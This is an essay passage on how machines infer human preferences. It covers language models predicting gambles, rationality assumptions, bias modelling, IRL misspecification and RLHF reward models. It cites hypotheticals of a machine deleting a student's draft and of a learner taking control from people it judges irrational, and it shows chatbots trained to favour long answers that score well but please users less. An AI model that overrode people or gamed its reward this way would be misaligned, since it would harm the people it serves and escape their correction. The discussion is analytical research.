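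In the first test, the models had to predict which gamble a person would choose. The test used 9,831 choices, and at least 15 people had answered each one. A typical choice might be between $5 for certain and a 60% chance of $10. The second option has the higher expected value, $6, so someone who always maximises expected value would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

The second test was Jern and colleagues' ranking task with sweets and electric shocks. The models compared the 47 choices two at a time, and Liu and colleagues combined the answers into a ranking. The table gives correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

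| Model | Predicted choices and highest expected value | Predicted choices and people's actual choices | Inferences about sweets and people's inferences | Inferences about shocks and people's inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
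| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

People's choices correlated only 0.48 with expected value, so GPT-4o predicted that people would maximise it much more consistently than they do. From Llama 3 70B to GPT-4o, the models' predictions moved closer to expected value but hardly any closer to what people did. Over the same range, their inferences about preferences became more like people's.

GPT-4o might simply have worked out the best answer and given it as the prediction. Without step-by-step reasoning, it predicted people's choices less accurately (a correlation of 0.48), but it also followed expected value much less closely (0.28). It does seem to take some account of who is choosing, because when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen.

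Liu and colleagues explain both results by noting that people don't choose very rationally but interpret other people's choices as if those people were rational. A language model that makes the same assumption will interpret choices much as people do but predict them badly. The researchers suggest that the training text may encourage the assumption, because editors remove mistakes and fallacies before publication.

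This is a plausible account of how a shared assumption could be inaccurate. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict other people's gambles, so we can't tell from their data whether people overestimate rationality as much as GPT-4o does. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich that did ask for such predictions. Its participants expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really were, though still risk-averse or risk-seeking where people generally are. They erred in the same direction as GPT-4o, though perhaps by less.

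The task with sweets also requires an observer to assume only that people tend to take what they like, not that they are perfectly rational, and people do take what they like in most choices between sweets. Jern and colleagues' participants learned more from seeing a choice repeated, as they should if they expect choices to be somewhat unreliable. Liu and colleagues overstate the case when they describe people as attributing almost perfect rationality to others. The two tests share the weaker assumption that others choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption predicts choices between gambles poorly, because people depart from expected value in systematic ways.

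The shocks are more informative, because people's rankings departed further from the rational models. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.87 with people's but at only 0.68 and 0.74 with those of the two rational models. Its judgements seem to depart from the rational models in some of the same ways people's do. Liu and colleagues think it may use some of the same shortcuts, but they didn't test which ones.

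### Newer language models

Researchers have since tested newer models, though mostly on the models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) likewise finds that leading reasoning models choose much as a rational maximiser would. In the same study, people were moderately consistent about gains and hardly consistent about losses, and conversational models were harder to describe with a simple formula.

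Better reasoning hasn't removed every influence of context. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the question presented the purchase as a treat rather than a practical need. People show a similar shift, which economic theory explains as paying more attention to quality and less to price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Some of the models' humanlike choices therefore probably came from a process unlike people's.

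These tests can't show what a model assumes about people, since a model could choose rationally and still expect people not to. Simulations of people come closer to showing this. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models took the place of participants in experiments on business decisions and were more rational on average than the real participants.

In one of those experiments, the models were more rational than people in one condition and less rational in the other. Forecasters chose how far to adjust a forecast after each new figure, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (follow it completely). When the underlying level was stable, the best value was 0 and people averaged 0.59. When it was unstable, the best value was 0.94 and people averaged 0.89. All the models reacted less than people in both conditions, which put them closer to the best value when the level was stable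 and further from it when it wasn't.

### Learning an assumption from text

GPT-4o's match with people is also evidence about whether the assumptions behind people's judgements are inborn. A language model starts training without any concept of a person, a desire or a mistake. It learns first by predicting text and later from people's ratings of its answers. After training, it can interpret choices between sweets almost exactly as the average student does.

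This weakens the case for inferring unlearned assumptions about minds from adults' agreement, since a general learner can reach much the same judgements by reading. It doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the model, like a child who learns to predict adults' verdicts, only has to predict what people would say.

Children can't have learned all their assumptions about other minds from language. A language model is trained on far more words than any child hears, and infants expect agents to act efficiently before they can understand speech. The model may also have learned some of its assumptions from text whose writers were born with them.

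## Building the assumptions into preference learners

To build people's shared expectations into a preference learner, a programmer has to write each one as a rule about the planner or the reward function. The experiments with infants and adults suggest five candidate rules. In all five, the reward for an action is the value of its outcome minus the cost of the action.

| Assumption | Rule for the learner | Evidence that people assume it | Strength |
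|---|---|---|---|
| Actions aim at objects or outcomes | Reward: depends on the outcome and the cost, not on which action produced the outcome | Infants of six and nine months expect a hand to reach for the same toy in a new place | Good |
| Means are efficient | Planner: for any reward function, usually picks the action with the highest reward | Many experiments with infants, with a modest average effect | Good at about 12 months, fairly good at six |
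| Costs paid reveal value | Reward: goals and costs share one scale | Three experiments at ten months and one on danger at 13 months, from overlapping teams | Moderate |
| Goals persist | Reward: an outcome keeps its value from one occasion to the next | Infants expect an agent to pursue the same object again, but adults allow for changes of mind | Moderate |
| Failed attempts reveal goals | Planner: picks an action for its intended result, and slips scatter around that result | Toddlers complete acts they have seen only fail, though critics dispute why | Moderate |

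This evidence is about whether people make these assumptions. A preference learner also needs the assumptions to be roughly true of the people it watches, and infants' looking times can't show whether they are.

### What the assumptions exclude

The rules in the table and the test below are original reasoning, not results from the literature. The test is whether the rules exclude the degenerate explanations, which fit any behaviour.

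An efficiency rule excludes the indifferent planner only if the programmer words it carefully. In the indifferent explanation every action earns zero, so a rule that people's actions must earn the most available reward would allow any behaviour. The rule has to cover what the planner would do with other reward functions. Given a reward function that strongly favoured tea, an indifferent planner would act exactly as before, but an efficient planner would not. Assuming that effort reduces reward also works, since an efficient person who wanted nothing would then make no effort.

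The assumption that people are usually efficient also excludes the planner that always picks the lowest reward. The negated version of the reasonable explanation is harder to exclude. In the earlier example of the chocolate buyer's two offers, each version implies one mistake, so the assumption doesn't favor either one. But if the learner also sees the buyer in 98 other situations, and the reasonable explanation implies ten mistakes across all 100, the negated version implies 90 and the assumption excludes it.

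A stricter rule, that people are always efficient, would be worse because it would also exclude the reasonable explanation, which includes a mistake. Of the five explanations of the buyer's offers, only the greedy one would clearly remain.

To exclude the greedy explanation, the learner needs the rule about outcomes. An offer of £3 leads to the same chocolate and the same loss of money whichever number came first. The greedy explanation assigns a reward to that offer after a high number but not after a low one, which the rule forbids. However, a defender of the explanation could count "having matched the number" as an outcome. The rule's effect therefore depends on what counts as an outcome, in this case and in others. If only chocolate and money count, then dancing and paying a rude seller less are both mistakes.

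The programmer could allow a longer list but require goals to be few and lasting. If a commuter walks home past 20 corners, the greedy explanation needs 20 separate rewards, while the explanation that the goal is home needs only one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a general preference for simplicity is insufficient, because it measures the length of a program, and a short program can build the greedy reward function from the person's policy. A limit on the number of goals differs because it applies directly to the reward function, no matter how short the program that produces it is.

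| Explanation | Rewards depend only on outcomes | Planner is usually efficient | Both, with few and lasting goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants nothing | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| The person hates whatever they do | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| The person wants the opposite of what they seem to want | Allowed | Excluded, given enough situations | Excluded |
| The person wants whatever they do | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
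| The person puts off work by mistake | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The person puts off work because they prefer to | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last two rows show the kind of case that a preference learner most needs to settle. Suppose a student can write an essay tonight, with a disutility of 6, or tomorrow under pressure, with a disutility of 8. The student puts it off. Perhaps this student counts everything a day away for 30% less, so tomorrow's 8 feels like 5.6. This student would have made the same choice a week earlier and may have no regrets. Or perhaps the student discounts hyperbolically, like Alice on her way past the doughnut shop. With k = 1, tomorrow's 8 feels like 4, so the student waits. A week earlier, the two disutilities felt like 0.75 and 0.89, so the student planned to write the essay on the first evening.

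Under both explanations, the student has a lasting goal, pursues it by sensible means and makes a sacrifice that shows they value it. An observer who knows about the broken plan can tell the explanations apart, but still can't tell whether the mistake was the delay or the plan.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates what could happen after building the wrong assumptions about human biases into a machine. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student misjudged how long it would take. A machine that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft to let the student write it again.

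### Robots that are easy to read

The efficiency expectation is definite enough to be useful to engineers. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa used it to plan robot movements that reveal their goal early. They drew on the psychological theory that observers expect rational action, and assumed that people watching a robot arm consider a goal less likely the more effort the movement would waste on the way there. With distance as the measure of effort, the idea is roughly:

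P(goal | movement so far) ∝ exp(−β × wasted distance) × P(goal)

The wasted distance is the distance travelled so far, plus the shortest remaining route to the goal, minus the shortest route from the start to the goal. Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right, and the robot wants the right-hand cup. If the hand moves straight towards that cup, then halfway there it has wasted nothing if its goal is the right-hand cup and 4.4 cm if its goal is the left-hand one. With β = 0.2 per centimetre, an observer who began by thinking the cups equally likely gives the right-hand cup a 71% chance. If the hand instead swings out and is 12 cm right of centre at the halfway point, it has wasted 2.2 cm if its goal is the right-hand cup and 11.8 cm if its goal is the left-hand one, and the observer gives the right-hand cup an 87% chance. The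 detour adds about 2 cm to the robot's path but makes its goal clear sooner.

Dragan and her colleagues called the straight movement predictable and the exaggerated one legible. Their experiments confirmed that the movement people expect isn't always the one that best shows them the goal. Later that year, Dragan and Srinivasa found that too much exaggeration made people less confident about where the robot was going. Viewers of a very odd movement may start to consider other goals, much as infants look for a hidden obstacle.

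This application avoids the hardest part of preference learning. The designers had given the robot its goal and needed to know only that viewers expect efficiency. A machine that learns preferences by watching people has no known goal to check its conclusions against.

### Writing biases in by hand

A programmer can add known biases to the list of possible planners, as Evans and colleagues did for temptation. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried a longer list of flaws on language models instructed to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities. The characters played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. The flaws included undervaluing the future, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating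 the last action and occasionally acting at random.

Abels and colleagues estimated the flaws and the preferences together. Their model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning, and the inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions. Researchers can check the inferred preferences against the instructions, though a language model may not fully adopt the priorities it receives.

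The model can make better predictions without correctly separating what people want from the flaws in their reasoning. In the equations, an agent that gives no weight to the future makes the same choices as one that may care a great deal about the future but never looks more than a step ahead.

The list may also be incomplete. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a handwritten list depends on which biases psychologists have discovered so far. A learner will probably treat the effects of any missing bias as something the person wants.

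### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested the alternative, learning the biases, in the small-grid experiments that Shah described in the interview with Filan. They simulated 12 kinds of people: perfect planners, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, each with and without random noise. Each grid had 14 × 14 squares, seven of them with rewards or penalties. The published version used 8,000 demonstrations, and one method received the true rewards for 7,000 of them, far more than the half Shah mentioned to Filan.

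The table shows how much of the greatest possible reward each method would earn for some of these simulated people, in per cent.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume noisy rationality | Learn the planner from known rewards | Learn the planner, starting close to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 |
| Noisy, otherwise unbiased | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
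| Noisy and overconfident | 7 | 84 | 79 | 86 |
| Noisy and short-sighted | 78 | 91 | 96 | 92 |
| Noisy, naive about temptation | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 |
| Average of all 12 | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The clearest failure is in the second row, where the learner that assumed perfect planning earned 9% of the possible reward for a person whose only fault was randomness. Under that assumption, the learner has to interpret every random step as something the person wanted.

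Shah and colleagues nevertheless reached a pessimistic conclusion about learning the bias. All four methods relied on a neural network that could plan only approximately. Replacing it with an exact planner raised the reward for a perfect planner to 98%, a larger gain than most of those from learning the bias. However, their full results support learning more than their conclusion suggests. The exact planner helped when the assumption about the person was right, but it earned only 9% for the noisy, unbiased person and averaged 72% over all 12, well below both methods that learned the planner.

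The experiment involved no real people. It also depended on people planning the same way in every grid, and Shah and colleagues think real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

Surprisingly, the method with known rewards did better for the noisy person who gives in to temptation (99%) than for the perfect planner (87%). A perfect planner walks straight to the best square and so reveals little about the others, while someone tempted by smaller rewards also reveals how much those rewards are worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related result about people who are still learning what to do. An observer who knows only that such a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero can in general work out the person's favourite action in each situation, but not how they rank the rest. If the person's choices instead become noisily rational,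 so that better actions are more likely, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, most accurately for situations the person often meets.

### Treating mistakes as economical thinking

Tan and colleagues propose a more general rule than a list of biases. On the theory of resource rationality, people make good use of limited time and attention, so a way of thinking is worth using if it has the highest value of:

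expected reward of the resulting action − cost of the thinking

Suppose comparing every phone contract would save someone £20 but take three hours, and they value an hour at £10. They are better off keeping their old contract. The choice looks like a mistake only to an observer who ignores the time that comparing takes. Tan and colleagues explain habits similarly, as a way to avoid planning that takes a lot of effort. They therefore think a preference learner should give more weight to decisions that people made after long thought.

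This approach can separate some mistakes from preferences. In 2018 Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed that people who hear a number start from it and adjust their estimate until more thought is no longer worth the effort. If so, more thought should move the price they name further from the number, while a real preference for recently heard numbers should stay the same however long they think. This gives the learner a reason to classify anchoring as a bias without relying on anyone's opinion of it.

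It works less well for procrastination. Some students think about their essay every day for a month and still leave it until the last night.

Tan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem where simplicity fails. I think it solves only part of the problem. A planner that ignores rewards or seeks the worst ones makes poor use of any amount of thought, so resource rationality excludes both. But it allows the greedy explanation, in which the person needs hardly any thought because they are rewarded for whatever they were going to do anyway. We still need the rule about few, lasting goals to exclude that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that anybody can carry out the programme in practice. They add that a version treating biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced would have to assume that people want roughly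 what evolution favoured.

### Using people's judgements of one another

Armstrong's own proposal, in *Humans interpreting humans*, is the normative assumption that one person's view of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about the other's actual preferences and rationality. Because almost everyone who hears about the social security digits thinks they bias the buyer, a machine could then learn that they do.

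According to the essay, researchers already rely on this assumption without admitting it. When they pick scenarios and adjust a model until the simulated agent seems human, they apply their own sense of what is reasonable. Armstrong doesn't object to the practice, but he objects to presenting it as a neutral technical adjustment.

Calling a verdict informative doesn't settle how much weight it deserves. Onlookers may be excellent at recognizing anger but poor at telling whether someone really wants to stop smoking. To find out, a researcher would have to compare their verdicts with what people actually want, which nobody can observe directly.

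Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers how a machine might learn to use such judgements. In his optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". These labels give the machine a rough understanding of what a preference is, so it can learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels, and can recognise lies and exaggerations.

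In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate them. Anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles racial bias or hindsight bias, and the moral preference for purity uses some of the same brain machinery as disgust. The machine would then form categories that fit those examples but misclassify other cases. It would treat a psychology paper as just more behaviour, something a person was likely to write. Armstrong argues that more intelligence wouldn't help, because the labels would not define the categories well enough.

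In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, so a gap between the two might point to a bias. A machine would then need fewer labels, but still some, because the gap doesn't show which side is mistaken. For example, a person who approves of dieting but doesn't diet may approve of it only because they think they ought to.

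### What a wrong assumption costs

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares two sources of error, people's irrationality and the observer's wrong idea of it, and finds that the wrong idea causes far more. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to notice. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to this person as the large one.

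Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors a learner can tolerate in its assumptions about how people choose. If the learner assumes perfect rationality, it can't safely tolerate any. If it assumes noisy rationality, it will still find the best policies for any person whose best action in each situation is also their most likely one, even if they depart from the formula in many other ways. But this condition fails for a buyer who usually overpays after seeing a high number, and for anyone who usually gives in at the door of the doughnut shop, because their most likely action is the mistake.

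An error in β does no harm if β is the same in every situation. A learner with the wrong β multiplies all its estimates of reward by the same number, which doesn't change how policies rank. So it matters little that infants' expectations don't supply a value for β.

Other small errors can also leave the inferred rewards far from the true ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated functions are about 0.71 apart. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future, or about the effects of the person's actions, there is no guarantee that the inferred rewards will be closer than 0.5 to the true ones.

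For example, suppose a person doesn't care whether they visit a café, and the learner assumes that each reward counts for 96% as much as the same reward one step earlier. It could explain this indifference by a reward of 96 for going in and −100 one step later for having to leave, because 0.96 × 100 = 96. If the true figure is 95%, the later loss counts for only 95, so the visit seems worth 1. Rewards of 96,000 and −100,000 fit the person's behaviour just as well, but make the visit seem worth 1,000. A machine that accepted these rewards might put the café ahead of everything the person really cares about.

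Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a huge error in the rewards, but their proof relies on a person whose oddities occur at exactly the actions the learner happened to see. They then show that, under a condition on how choices respond to rewards, the expected error in the rewards is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that a person who already prefers an option never switches away from it when it becomes more rewarding.

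They also tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash early. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true, and don't establish how often their condition holds. The game also required the learner to infer only one number, the position of a landing pad, and I think this explains much of the disagreement. The café example needs two large rewards that cancel each other out, which a learner inferring a single number can't produce. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount rate no longer has this effect if only one event carries a reward. Limiting the number of goals would therefore both exclude the greedy explanation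 and reduce the harm from small errors elsewhere.

Even a learner that correctly explains a person's behaviour could act badly on that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override a person's behaviour. If the person makes mistakes, the machine can always get more of what the person wants by making them pursue their goals perfectly, so it would have a reason to take control from anyone it had correctly judged irrational. They acknowledge that their equations do not yet represent self-determination.

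### Systems trained on human text and ratings

Language models have absorbed a huge number of human verdicts about mistakes and preferences, and GPT-4o interpreted choices between sweets much as people do. This looks like Armstrong's optimistic scenario, but programmers still build an assumption into the usual way of training chatbots on ratings. The reward model, the program that learns to predict raters' choices, normally relies on noisy rationality. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that this treats raters as rational judges of their own long-term goals, although anchoring, framing and many other influences affect their answers.

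If raters consistently prefer longer answers because length impresses them, the reward model learns that people want length. The chatbot is then trained to produce answers that score well without straying too far from its original behaviour, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this training can amplify the raters' biases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how by treating the reward model's score as a mixture of real quality and an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. Suppose a short answer would satisfy 80% of users and a long one 60%, and that the score is 70% quality and 30% length, with length counting as 0 for the short answer and 1 for the long one. The short answer scores 0.56 and the long one 0.72. A chatbot that initially gives each answer half the time satisfies 70% of users. If training weights each answer's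 original probability by exp(score / 0.1), the chatbot will give the long answer 83% of the time and satisfy only 63% of users.

Researchers are trying to correct for such influences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the reward model separate information about an answer's length, harmfulness and relevance, and about whether it refuses the request, partly so that researchers can see how much length affects the score. They still have to decide how much it should, since some answers are better for being longer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers β for suspect ratings and leaves part of that decision to a language model, which judges where a rater was probably biased. In practice, this is close to Armstrong's proposal. The language model learned from people what counts as a bias, so the system uses other human judgements to correct the raters'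 judgements.

Preference learners therefore still need explicit assumptions, but these can be much shorter than a theory of human error. A programmer might only need to state whose judgements count, on which questions, and what should happen when those judgements conflict with the user's own choices. Without this, the system absorbs the judgements of whoever wrote its training text and rated its answers. Those people may agree with one another about honour, self-control or duty more than they agree with the users.

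Averaging people's verdicts doesn't help when they disagree, for example about whether Joe in the cafeteria really wants the fruit or the cake. Tan and colleagues prefer to look for standards of conduct that people with different values could agree on. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that an AI system should estimate what people would agree to if they bargained under ideal conditions, and use quicker rules of thumb when a full estimate isn't worth the effort. People who disagree about what Joe wants might still agree that a machine should ask him, or leave both dishes where he can see them. The machine could follow that agreement without settling which choice would be the mistake.

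A shared error is harder to deal with because it looks like knowledge. If 101 raters each judge 70% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is almost always right. But if they all go wrong on the same 30% of cases, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more raters who make the same mistakes doesn't help. A company could prevent one such error, outcome bias, by not telling its raters how a decision turned out, but it would do so only if somebody had already judged that the outcome is irrelevant to whether the decision was a good one.
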